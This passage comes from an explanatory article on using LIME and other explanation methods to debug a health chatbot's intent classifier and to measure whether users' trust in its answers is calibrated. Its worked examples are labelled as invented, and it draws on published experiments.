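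*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Weak models gave less faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of capability, larger models' explanations weren't reliably more faithful.

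These findings are compatible. A reason can be informative on average and still omit the detail that decided a particular case, and correcting a third of the errors still left two thirds. In a health chatbot, the omitted detail could be what caused it to give the wrong answer to a message about chest pain.

The scores can't be compared directly with LIME's, because they are based on predictions about a model's behaviour, while LIME's are mostly based on deleting words. But a chatbot team could test both kinds of explanation in the same way. The team would show people either LIME's word weights or the model's stated reason for its choice of intent for "fever after second jab", then ask them which intent the chatbot will choose for "headache after second jab" and "fever before second jab". The more faithful explanation should lead to more correct predictions, and the test uses only messages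 a user might really send.

This works only when the same model classifies the message and generates the explanation. VIRA's classifier, RoBERTa, can't generate text. If a developer asked GPT-4 to explain RoBERTa's classification, the explanation would be a guess, and it would probably read well whether or not it was true.

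## Using explanations to find a faulty classifier before release

Before releasing a new intent classifier, a chatbot team can read only a small share of the explanations that LIME could produce. VIRA's test set alone has 2,139 messages, and reading one explanation for each would take about 36 hours at one minute per explanation. So the team has to judge the whole classifier from a few dozen explanations at most.

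The team is mainly looking for *shortcuts*, which are words or other features that go with the right answer in the collected data but won't in real use. Test accuracy can't reveal a shortcut if the test data contain it too. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives an example from the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. "Posting", a word from the message header, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism. The pattern is much the same in the test posts, according to a 2016 blog post by the LIME team. A classifier can therefore do well on the test by recognising "Posting", then fail on texts without headers. Deleting the headers doesn't fully solve this, because the classifier then relies on the names of people who posted often.

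### Choosing which messages to explain

If a developer picks ten messages at random, several may have nearly the same explanation. *Submodular pick*, from the 2016 paper, chooses messages whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible.

It starts by running LIME on every candidate message. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of the weight of word *j* in message *i*, ignoring its sign, the importance of the word is

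*I*ⱼ = √(*W*₁ⱼ + *W*₂ⱼ + … + *W*ₙⱼ)

The score of a set of messages is the total importance of all words that have a non-zero weight in at least one of them, with each word counted once. The method starts with the highest-scoring message, then repeatedly adds the message that raises the set's score most, until the set has as many messages as the developer is willing to read. The resulting set is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of that size.

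Here is an invented example with five messages, in which every important word has a weight of 1.

| Message | Important words | Score alone | Added after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "fever after second jab" | fever, jab | 3.41 | 0 |
| B. "fever and sore arm after jab" | fever, sore, jab | 4.83 | – |
| C. "jab while pregnant" | jab, pregnant | 3.41 | 1.41 |
| D. "hello, pregnant and worried" | hello, pregnant | 2.41 | 2.41 |
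| E. "sore arm from jab" | sore, jab | 3.41 | 0 |

"Jab" is important in four messages, so its importance is √4 = 2. "Fever", "sore" and "pregnant" have √2 ≈ 1.41 each, and "hello" has 1. The method picks B first. A and E then add nothing new, so it picks D, even though D scores lowest on its own. Together, B and D cover all five words, including the suspicious "hello", which a random pair would include only 40% of the time.

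The 2016 paper tested the method with simulated users. It added ten artificial words to product reviews. Each word was more common in one class in the training and validation data but equally common in both classes in the test data. The paper then trained pairs of random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. A simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. Over 800 runs, simulated users chose the better forest most often when they used LIME with submodular pick. Its lead over random pick was largest when they saw few explanations.

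The method needs some adjustment for chat messages. LIME usually gives every word of a short message some weight, so every word would count as covered and the method would favour long messages. Keeping only the top two or three words of each explanation avoids this. Explaining all of VIRA's test messages would take about seven hours at 12 seconds each. The importance formula also favours common words, so the method could still miss a dangerous but rare shortcut. Running the method separately on the messages of each high-risk intent makes this less likely.

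### The 2016 experiments with people

The LIME team then tested whether people could notice the fault in the newsgroup classifier. The team trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a cleaned version, after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to estimate real-world accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
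|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful outside the newsgroups. But a developer who relied on test accuracy would have released it.

Crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts. Each explanation showed up to six words. The workers then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method that removes one word at a time, and either submodular pick or random pick selected the posts. A group of 100 workers tested each of the four combinations. All four helped workers identify the better classifier, and LIME with submodular pick worked best.

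In the next experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. In the first round, ten workers each saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The team then retrained the classifier separately for each worker. Five new workers did the same for each of those ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know that these pages existed, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random pick. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took less than 11 minutes.

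With submodular pick, the three rounds removed 200 words on average. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of these, and all of them agreed on 68. Three rounds can show at most 300 different words, so the workers deleted at least two thirds of what they saw. The experiment had no group that deleted words without explanations, for example from a list of the most frequent words, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from LIME.

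In the best-known experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, and the mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

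| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, but no group saw the photos a second time without explanations. Nearly half of the students had already thought of the snow, and others might have noticed it on a second look, especially after being asked how the classifier worked. The students also never judged a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would lower trust in a good one too.

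For the newsgroup experiments, at least, the 2016 paper cites some outside evidence on what people notice without explanations. In an earlier study, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these posts and still missed the serious problems in the data.

In all three experiments, though, the faults were easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted them. "Posting", for example, clearly has nothing to do with atheism. This fault was also widespread. If 22% of posts contain a word, there is a 77% chance that at least one of six random posts will include it. If a shortcut appears in 1% of a chatbot's messages, the chance of finding it in ten random messages is 10%, and a developer would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

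### Faults that nobody is looking for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the developer doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees or recognise dog breeds. For some of the classifiers, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the classifier learned to rely on it.

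To check that it had, they added the cue to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes and measured how many switched to the class that went with the cue. They called a classifier faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

The study covered gradient-based heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation, but not LIME. When an image contained the tag, a faulty classifier's heatmaps highlighted it. The heatmaps were much less reliable for the blurred background, and they often highlighted the tag even for a normal classifier that ignored it. LIME may be less prone to such false alarms because it calculates its weights from actual changes in the classifier's output, but irrelevant words can still get small weights, as the toy classifier in the earlier sections shows.

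Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Normal classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
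|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3. This helps a little, but a 3 means undecided and would be unlikely to stop a release. The only group that rejected the faulty classifier had both a warning and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation method on this task.

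Text is probably easier in one respect, because a misleading word is always visible. Bastings and colleagues tested LIME on BERT by planting made-up words in texts, as described earlier. With 3,000 samples, 98% to 100% of LIME's top words were the planted ones when a single word decided the label. When two words decided it together, only 59% to 88% of its top two words were the planted ones. A simple gradient method scored 87% to 100% across all the rules, so a team with access to the model's parameters should probably run it as well. LIME also did better on average when it replaced words with BERT's symbol for unknown words than when it deleted them.

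These scores are for texts that contain the shortcut, and real shortcuts are harder to spot than made-up words. Bastings and colleagues cite research in which film-review classifiers largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) includes a review with "Rating: 4/10", for which LIME's top word was "vampire" and another method's was "10". If the classifier was relying on the rating, a developer who read only LIME's top word would have missed the shortcut.

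Chat messages also contain cues that LIME can't show. By default, it never deletes punctuation or emoji, because it treats them as gaps between words. If a classifier relied on "!!!" to recognise an emergency, LIME's explanations would still list only ordinary words. LIME also gives no separate weight to message length.

Another approach is to start from the training data instead of individual predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ask a language model to propose surface patterns, each written as a small program that can check any text for the pattern. They keep patterns that are statistically associated with a label, both in the sample where they found the association and in a second one. They then have a language model edit the pattern out of real texts without changing the meaning, and measure

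Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)

If the average Δ*p* is clearly negative, the classifier relies on the pattern. This check is needed because an association in the data doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence contradicts or follows from the other. In these data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when the word "never" appears. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, while RoBERTa relied on only six and ignored the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. For film reviews, the check found no pattern that the classifiers relied on.

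This search doesn't depend on a developer happening to open the right message, but it can find only the candidate patterns that the language model generates. Its success on MNLI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have written about those shortcuts for years and the language model's training data may have included their work.

### Checking a health intent classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, survey systems in which people use explanations to find faults in a text classifier and give feedback to correct them. They consider this useful when the training data contain biases or artefacts. For a health chatbot, the worst faults are those that send an urgent message to a routine answer, so the search should start there:

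1. List every test message that the classifier confused between an urgent intent and a routine one. Add correct predictions with a narrow margin, and a submodular pick from the rest, since a correct prediction can also depend on a shortcut.
2. Explain both intents for each message and subtract one set of weights from the other.
3. Ask someone with medical knowledge to mark the words that shouldn't affect the choice. Greetings are an obvious example. Brand names are less clear, because some intents may really be about one brand.
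4. Edit each suspected word out of real messages, add it to others, and run the classifier again. The edited messages should read naturally and keep their medical meaning.
5. Correct the training data, retrain, and repeat the edits. Then test the classifier on new messages.

Removing words that look uninformative before step 3 can hide a fault in the classifier. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) found underscores, numbers and words such as "no" and "and" among the 20 words that LIME selected most often, and also shows the chart with such words removed. The chart is easier to read without them, but if a classifier relies on underscores, the developer needs to know. "No" can also be informative, because it reverses the meaning of "fever" in "no fever".

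For step 4, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected cue and explaining the model's prediction for the class associated with that cue. For example, if greetings push messages towards the routine intent, a developer who explains only messages without greetings will miss the problem.

#### A worked case

This case and its numbers are invented. A vaccine chatbot has an urgent intent, whose answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and a routine side-effects intent. The classifier gets 91% of test messages right but sends 12 of the 60 urgent ones to the routine answer. One of those 12 is "hi, my throat feels tight since the Pfizer jab". For each word, the developer subtracts LIME's weight for the urgent intent from its weight for the routine one, which gives 0.31 for "hi", 0.14 for "Pfizer", −0.17 for "tight" and −0.22 for "throat". The greeting and the brand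 name both seem to favour the routine answer, so the developer edits them.

| Edit | Probability of routine intent | Probability of urgent intent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Delete "hi" | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Replace "hi" with "good morning" | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Delete "Pfizer" | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Replace "Pfizer" with "Moderna" | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Without the greeting, the user would have got the urgent answer. The brand name hardly matters in complete messages, so the 0.14 weight LIME gave it probably came from the incomplete texts LIME samples.

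One message could be an exception, so the developer looks at the rest. Eight of the 12 misrouted messages contain a greeting, compared with three of the 48 that the classifier got right. Adding "hi" to the 45 correctly routed messages without a greeting makes 11 switch to the routine intent. As a control, the developer adds "today" to the same 45 messages, and only one switches. The 24% switch rate for "hi" is far below the 85% that Adebayo and colleagues required for a faulty classifier, but it is unacceptable for messages about emergencies.

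The fault comes from the training data. The routine examples came from real chats, and 35% of them start with a greeting. Staff wrote the urgent examples as bare symptoms, and only 2% of those start with one. To fix this, nurses write 100 new urgent messages in the style of real users. The developer keeps 50 of these for the final test and adds the other 50 to the training data. The developer also adds copies of older urgent messages with various greetings, until greetings are equally common in both intents. Stripping greetings from every message before classification would be simpler, but the classifier might then rely on some other sign of a real chat, as the newsgroup classifier relied on people's names.

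Across five versions retrained with different seeds, adding "hi" changes the predicted intent of between zero and two of the 45 messages. The version chosen for release misroutes three of the nurses' 50 test messages. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 17%, so the team asks for more messages before it decides. The developer also generates explanations for the three errors. For "lips swollen after jab", the word "swollen" has the largest weight for the routine intent. In the training data, "swollen" nearly always describes an arm.

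## Deciding what to show users and measuring whether their trust fits

A classifier that has passed these checks will still misroute some messages, and some of the medical texts it chooses from will contain mistakes. The chatbot team therefore has to decide what to show alongside an answer to help users catch these errors. LIME's word highlights are one option, but they help with only some kinds of error.

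### Four ways an answer can be wrong

The table gives invented examples for a vaccine chatbot like VIRA.

| Why the answer is wrong | Example | Words in colour | Could a layperson notice from the highlights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier misread the message | "can I have the vaccine with hay fever" gets the answer about side effects | "fever" | Usually |
| The stored answer is wrong or outdated | "fever after second jab" gets a text based on last year's guideline | "fever", "jab" | No |
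| The answer is right in general but not for this person | The same message comes from someone having chemotherapy, for whom a fever can be an emergency | "fever", "jab" | No |
| The question is outside the chatbot's scope | "fever after tick bite" gets the answer about vaccine side effects | "fever" | Sometimes |

Only the hay fever case is a clear yes. The user can see that the chatbot picked up on "fever" and misunderstood the question. But a plain restatement ("You are asking about side effects") would probably work as well, and users wouldn't have to learn what the colours mean. Sometimes it would work better. In the earlier example, "lips swollen after jab", "swollen" pulled the message towards the routine answer. A highlight on "swollen" looks like a good reason for that answer, whereas "You are asking about common side effects" gives someone with swollen lips a chance to object.

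An outdated answer gets the same highlights as a correct one, which could reassure users when they should be cautious. Showing the date of the answer's last medical review would be more useful.

The person having chemotherapy may not have mentioned it, and LIME can only weigh words in the message. If they had written "on chemo", the lack of colour on "chemo" would be a clue only to someone who already knows that chemotherapy makes a fever more dangerous.

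In the tick bite example, an attentive user may notice that the chatbot ignored "tick". But the highlights don't show that the chatbot has no answer about ticks, so the user may waste time rephrasing the question.

A team should count how often each kind of error occurs in its own logs before designing a display. If most errors are in the stored texts, even faithful highlights will do little good.

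### What users can check, and at what effort

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, which would explain why the four cases differ.

Two of their examples use highlighted text to explain an AI's answer. In one, an AI says where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted text that names Ulm, so the reader can see that the answer is right. In the other, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise at the beginning, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. Those highlights may accurately show what the AI relied on, but they don't show whether its classification was right.

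To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

By this argument, users of a health chatbot can verify the routing as soon as they see which question it is answering, because they know what they meant to ask, but they can't verify the medical advice from word weights. Fok and Weld also hold that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. The restated intent is both verifiable and faithful, since it is the intent the chatbot acted on, while a LIME explanation of that choice can be wrong.

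Being able to check is not enough if checking takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and this path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

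In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, because tracing a path is much less work than solving a maze that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but were laborious to follow, and worked no better than no explanation. Another version coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw it, but none of them followed a wrong suggestion. Over-reliance also fell when the reward for solving a maze correctly rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

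Word highlights have no equivalent of the wall, the visible flaw that came with every wrong suggestion in the mazes. If an answer is outdated, its highlights contain no flaw for the user to find. A one-line restatement of the user's question comes closest to the wall, because users need only a second or two to compare it with what they meant.

#### Objections

Explanations can reveal a serious flaw without proving the answer wrong. A user who sees "hi" highlighted as the reason for an answer about a tight throat has good grounds for suspicion. Fok and Weld accept this, citing a lung cancer classifier that relies on a mark outside the lung, but they think it rarely helps in practice. An AI often makes a mistake for a believable reason, as in the "swollen" example. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then the user may reject good advice.

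The 29 tasks are also weaker evidence for the argument than their number suggests. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, in tasks whose results were already known. The five successes include mazes and trivia questions, which have definite answers, while many of the failures involve predictions about people's behaviour, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the explanations. The maze experiments are better evidence because they compared explanations within the same task.

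A third doubt is whether people will check at all. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, cite a study that tracked 900 American adults online. When these adults saw an AI-generated summary, they clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits. People may well take more care over a symptom than an ordinary search, as the maze rewards suggest. But Jaidka and Cai add that users differ in their ability and motivation to verify, and that even careful people tend to choose reassurance under pressure. Someone with a fever at three in the morning is unlikely to open a guideline. This is a reason for the chat itself to show whatever the user should check, in as few words as possible.

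### What the chatbot can display

*Highlights* take up little space, but they need a label so that users don't mistake the coloured words for the medically important ones. The highlights could appear only when users click a link such as "Why this answer?"

The restated intent should be specific enough for users to notice when the classifier has misread their message. "You are asking about the vaccine" fits nearly every message that VIRA receives, so it would help users spot very few errors.

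*The runner-up intent* helps when the classifier confuses two similar questions. For "fever after second jab", the chatbot could answer about side effects in general and add a button for "Are side effects worse after the second shot?". The button doesn't help if the right intent isn't near the top of the classifier's list, or isn't on it at all.

*A confidence figure* is easy to misread. In the first section's example, the classifier gave the side-effects intent a probability of 0.62. A user who sees "62% sure" may well think that the medical advice has a 62% chance of being right, but the figure covers only the routing. Even for routing it may be inaccurate, so the team would first have to check how many test messages with scores around 0.62 the classifier got right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, includes displays of the AI's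 uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately, but it cites only one experiment for this.

*A clarifying question* makes the user choose before any advice appears. VIRA's menu of three intents does this when no intent reaches the threshold. Suppose that a question costs the user *c* in time and annoyance, that a wrong answer costs *C*, and that the question always leads to the right answer. If the chosen intent is right with probability *p*, asking is worthwhile when

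(1 − *p*) · *C* > *c*

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as an extra question, the chatbot should ask whenever *p* is below 0.8. If it is a hundred times as bad, the chatbot should ask whenever *p* is below 0.99. A single threshold for all intents therefore makes little sense in a chatbot that handles both mild side effects and emergencies. Questions can also help avoid advice that is wrong for a particular person. For example, the chatbot can ask about pregnancy or a weakened immune system before it gives advice about fever.

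*Handing over to a person* is the only option here that can help with all four kinds of error, but it needs staff and may mean a wait. For emergencies, a fixed message with the ambulance number should come first. The chatbot can show this message even when the urgent intent is not the most probable one. In the earlier example, "hi, my throat feels tight since the Pfizer jab", the classifier chose the routine intent but gave the urgent one a probability of 0.36, which is far too high to ignore.

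A sensible default is probably for the chatbot to restate the detected intent in one line and offer the second most likely intent as a button for most messages, but to ask a question or hand over to a person when the stakes are high.

### ChatrEx: explaining a breakdown

The best-developed example of such a display is in *ChatrEx* (Khurana, Alamzadeh and Chilana, 2021), which presents a prototype chatbot for Google Sheets. When the chatbot fails to understand a request, the user can click on "@explainbot". The chatbot then shows, step by step, which parts of the request it recognised, with examples in green. It marks in red the part that caused the problem and lists the closest alternatives, each with a match percentage. One version shows this in the chat window, and another shows it as a guided tour on top of the spreadsheet.

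Fourteen people tried two versions of the chatbot, one with keyword highlights and one with no explanation. The highlights were green for words the chatbot had recognised and orange for words it had not. The table shows how many of the 14 rated each version favourably.

| Version | Useful | Helped with recognising the reason for the breakdown | Helped with the next step | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
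| Steps in the chat window | 11 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Guided tour | 12 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Keyword highlights | 8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| No explanation | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With the highlights, nine people could see some of the places where the chatbot had failed, but they struggled to understand why. Only four found the highlights helpful for deciding what to do next, the same number as with no explanation. The list of alternatives seems to be what helped people decide. One participant chose a function because it was a 45% match and its description fitted what they wanted. This supports showing the runner-up intent, though the study is small, and its significance tests treat 56 ratings from 14 people as if they were independent.

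It also covers an easier situation than a health chatbot's. The chatbot couldn't do or couldn't interpret each of the eight tasks, and it told the user so every time. A user who gets a confident answer to the wrong question sees no error message and has no reason to ask for an explanation.

The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Every version of the chatbot failed at every task, yet about half of the participants called the versions with step-by-step explanations trustworthy. They may have meant that the chatbot was honest about its limits. But Khurana and colleagues recorded only what people reported, so the study can't show whether the participants would have handled the chatbot's advice better.

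### Why a trust score is not enough

Trust, reliance and calibration need separate measurements. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing what people do with advice. To measure calibration, they also need to know which advice was right.

People's trust in AI often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

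Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't solve the problem. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each picked an AI system they had used and rated how much they trusted it and how well they felt their trust matched its performance. The two ratings correlated at 0.63. People who felt well calibrated also reported relying on the system more.

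This may mean that experienced users trust good systems and know it. We would also expect this result if people who trust too much are confident in their judgment. As Rehman acknowledges, the survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it has no independent measure of how well the systems performed. It also didn't record which systems people had in mind.

Researchers can also look for signs of trust in real conversations instead of using questionnaires. Friedman and colleagues did this for VIRA with the labels described in the first section. Seven crowd workers read each message along with the chatbot message before it, and the team kept only labels on which at least 60% of the workers agreed. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.54 for the level of trust and 0.48 for its target. These values are reasonable for such a subjective judgment,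 but far from perfect.

Friedman and colleagues suggest using low trust as a signal to bring in a person during the conversation, or to find troublesome answers afterwards. A BERT model trained on tweets about COVID-19 got 90% of the trust labels right, but it found only 31% of the messages that showed distrust of the chatbot. The 31% is a rough figure, because such messages made up 1% of the data and the test set contained only about nine of them.

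These labels can't measure calibration either, since they don't record whether VIRA's answer was right. A typical message labelled as distrust of the chatbot is "You are not answering my question". If VIRA had just misrouted that user's message, the distrust was justified, and making the chatbot more persuasive to reduce such messages would make matters worse. "What is the best vaccine for me?" is labelled as high trust, but it mainly shows that the user wants a vaccine.

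### A worked case

In this invented example, a team tests 100 chatbot answers with and without explanations. Of the answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Accepting an answer means doing what it recommends, and a correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
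| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All answers accepted | 84 | 91 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 5 = 81 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 30 points | 20 points |
| Cost if following wrong advice is five times as bad as rejecting right advice | 12 × 5 + 8 = 68 | 15 × 5 + 4 = 79 |

With the explanations, users follow four more right answers but also three more wrong ones. Given the harm assumed for each kind of error, this makes them worse off. The explanations reduce total harm only if following wrong advice is less than 4/3 times as bad as rejecting right advice, and for medical advice it is often much worse than that. A team that looked only at acceptance or at correct decisions would miss this and call the explanations a success. Scores on a trust questionnaire would probably also rise, since people accepted more answers.

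With explanations, users do hardly better than someone who ignores the chatbot completely, which would give a total loss of 80. Accepting everything would give a loss of 100, even though the chatbot is right 80% of the time. When accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, a person who can't tell the two apart should follow the chatbot only if it is right more than 5/6 of the time, or about 83%. Calibrated trust therefore depends on the stakes as well as on accuracy.

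The gap of 20 points also needs some care. When people accept nearly everything, both rates approach 100% and the gap has to shrink, even if people are as good at spotting errors as before. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these effects, measures discrimination as

*d*′ = *z*(acceptance rate for right answers) − *z*(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Here *d*′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 without explanations and 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97 with them. Users can tell right from wrong advice about as well as before. What has changed is mostly their willingness to say yes, so the explanations persuaded them without informing them.

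Something similar happened in an experiment with 240 people, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photos with technical specifications. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them made people follow the advice more often, although the AI was by design right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. When the two disagreed, seeing them made no difference to people's decisions. The extra detail made the advice more persuasive without making errors easier to detect. A chatbot that shows both a restated intent and matching highlights could have the same effect, because two displays from one classifier can look like independent confirmation.

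### Accounting for what people would have done anyway

People can accept advice without relying on it. Some of the 72 people who accepted right answers might have stayed at home with their fever even if they hadn't asked the chatbot. Many experiments therefore record people's decisions before and after showing them the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design.

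It allows two more precise measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept / all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

If 30 of 40 people who first decide wrongly switch after getting correct advice, relative AI reliance is 0.75. If 4 of 10 people who first decide correctly keep their decision after getting wrong advice, relative self-reliance is 0.4. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be measured from cases where the first decision already matches the advice.

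The drawback of making people commit to a decision before they see a health chatbot's advice is that many ask it because they haven't decided yet. Committing first may also make them think harder than they would at home. The alternative is to compare people who get advice with a separate group that gets none. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such groups to estimate acceptance from the change in people's decisions. For example, if 40% of people without advice would stay at home, and 70% do so when the chatbot recommends it, the advice has raised the share by 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the acceptance rate is 0.5.

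Fok and Weld raise another problem with grading each decision by its outcome. Following a highly reliable adviser is reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people rely on the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would themselves. An experimenter can partly measure this by judging how often people accept the AI's advice over many answers, rather than judging each decision separately.

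### A sound experiment

To test whether highlights help, a team could give participants short medical scenarios, each with a message and the chatbot's answer. Participants would then choose whether to stay at home, call a doctor, call an ambulance or do something else. Doctors would decide the right choice for each scenario beforehand. The task should offer several choices because people who guess in a yes-or-no task will agree with the AI half of the time. At the end, the team should tell all participants which answers were wrong.

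Vasconcelos and colleagues made exactly six of 30 suggestions wrong in their smaller mazes and placed them at random. A health experiment could do the same. The wrong answers should include all four kinds of error, and the team should report the results for each kind. An average could hide that highlights help people with misread messages or make them more likely to follow outdated answers.

The participants would be divided at random into five groups:

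- People who see the scenario and no chatbot answer.
- People who see the answer only.
- People who see the answer and a restated intent.
- People who see the answer and LIME's highlights.
- People who see the answer and meaningless highlights.

The last group is included because research cited by Fok and Weld found that explanations can raise trust regardless of their quality. If meaningless highlights change people's decisions as much as real ones do, people are responding to the presence of colour rather than to which words are coloured. The meaningless version should colour the same number of words as the real one, but picking them at random works poorly for short messages. When two of four words are coloured, a random pair has a 5 in 6 chance of including at least one word from the real explanation, so it is better to colour the words with the least weight.

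The main outcome should be the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, along with a total penalty for mistakes, using weights the team sets before seeing the data. Trust questionnaires can still help explain the results. A bonus for correct decisions would give participants some reason to check the answers, though far less than a real illness would.

The number of participants needed depends on the wrong answers, since there are few of them. Each group has to make about 150 independent judgments of wrong answers to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in how often participants accept them. Judgments by the same person are correlated, however. If the correlation is 0.2 and each person judges six wrong answers, the team needs about 50 people per group. If only a quarter of the wrong answers come from misread messages and the team wants a result for those alone,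 it needs about 110 per group, or 550 in all. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average.

Of those 22 experiments, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Laypeople are the right participants for a health chatbot, but crowd workers are used to screens and questionnaires, so the team should also recruit people who resemble its users. For misread messages, the team should use mistakes its own classifier has made, with the highlights LIME produces for them. Invented mistakes tend to be too obvious, and real ones can look reasonable, as the "swollen" example shows.

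## Experiments with lay users of health chatbots

No published experiment seems to have shown users of a health chatbot LIME explanations of its intent classifier and then checked which advice they accepted. Researchers have tested only parts of this. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) gave members of the public SHAP explanations of a cancer-risk calculator, not a chatbot. In *Resilient Chatbots* (2019), Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare eight ways for a chatbot to recover from a misunderstanding. The workers generally favoured explanations and lists of options, but the study recorded only their preferences.

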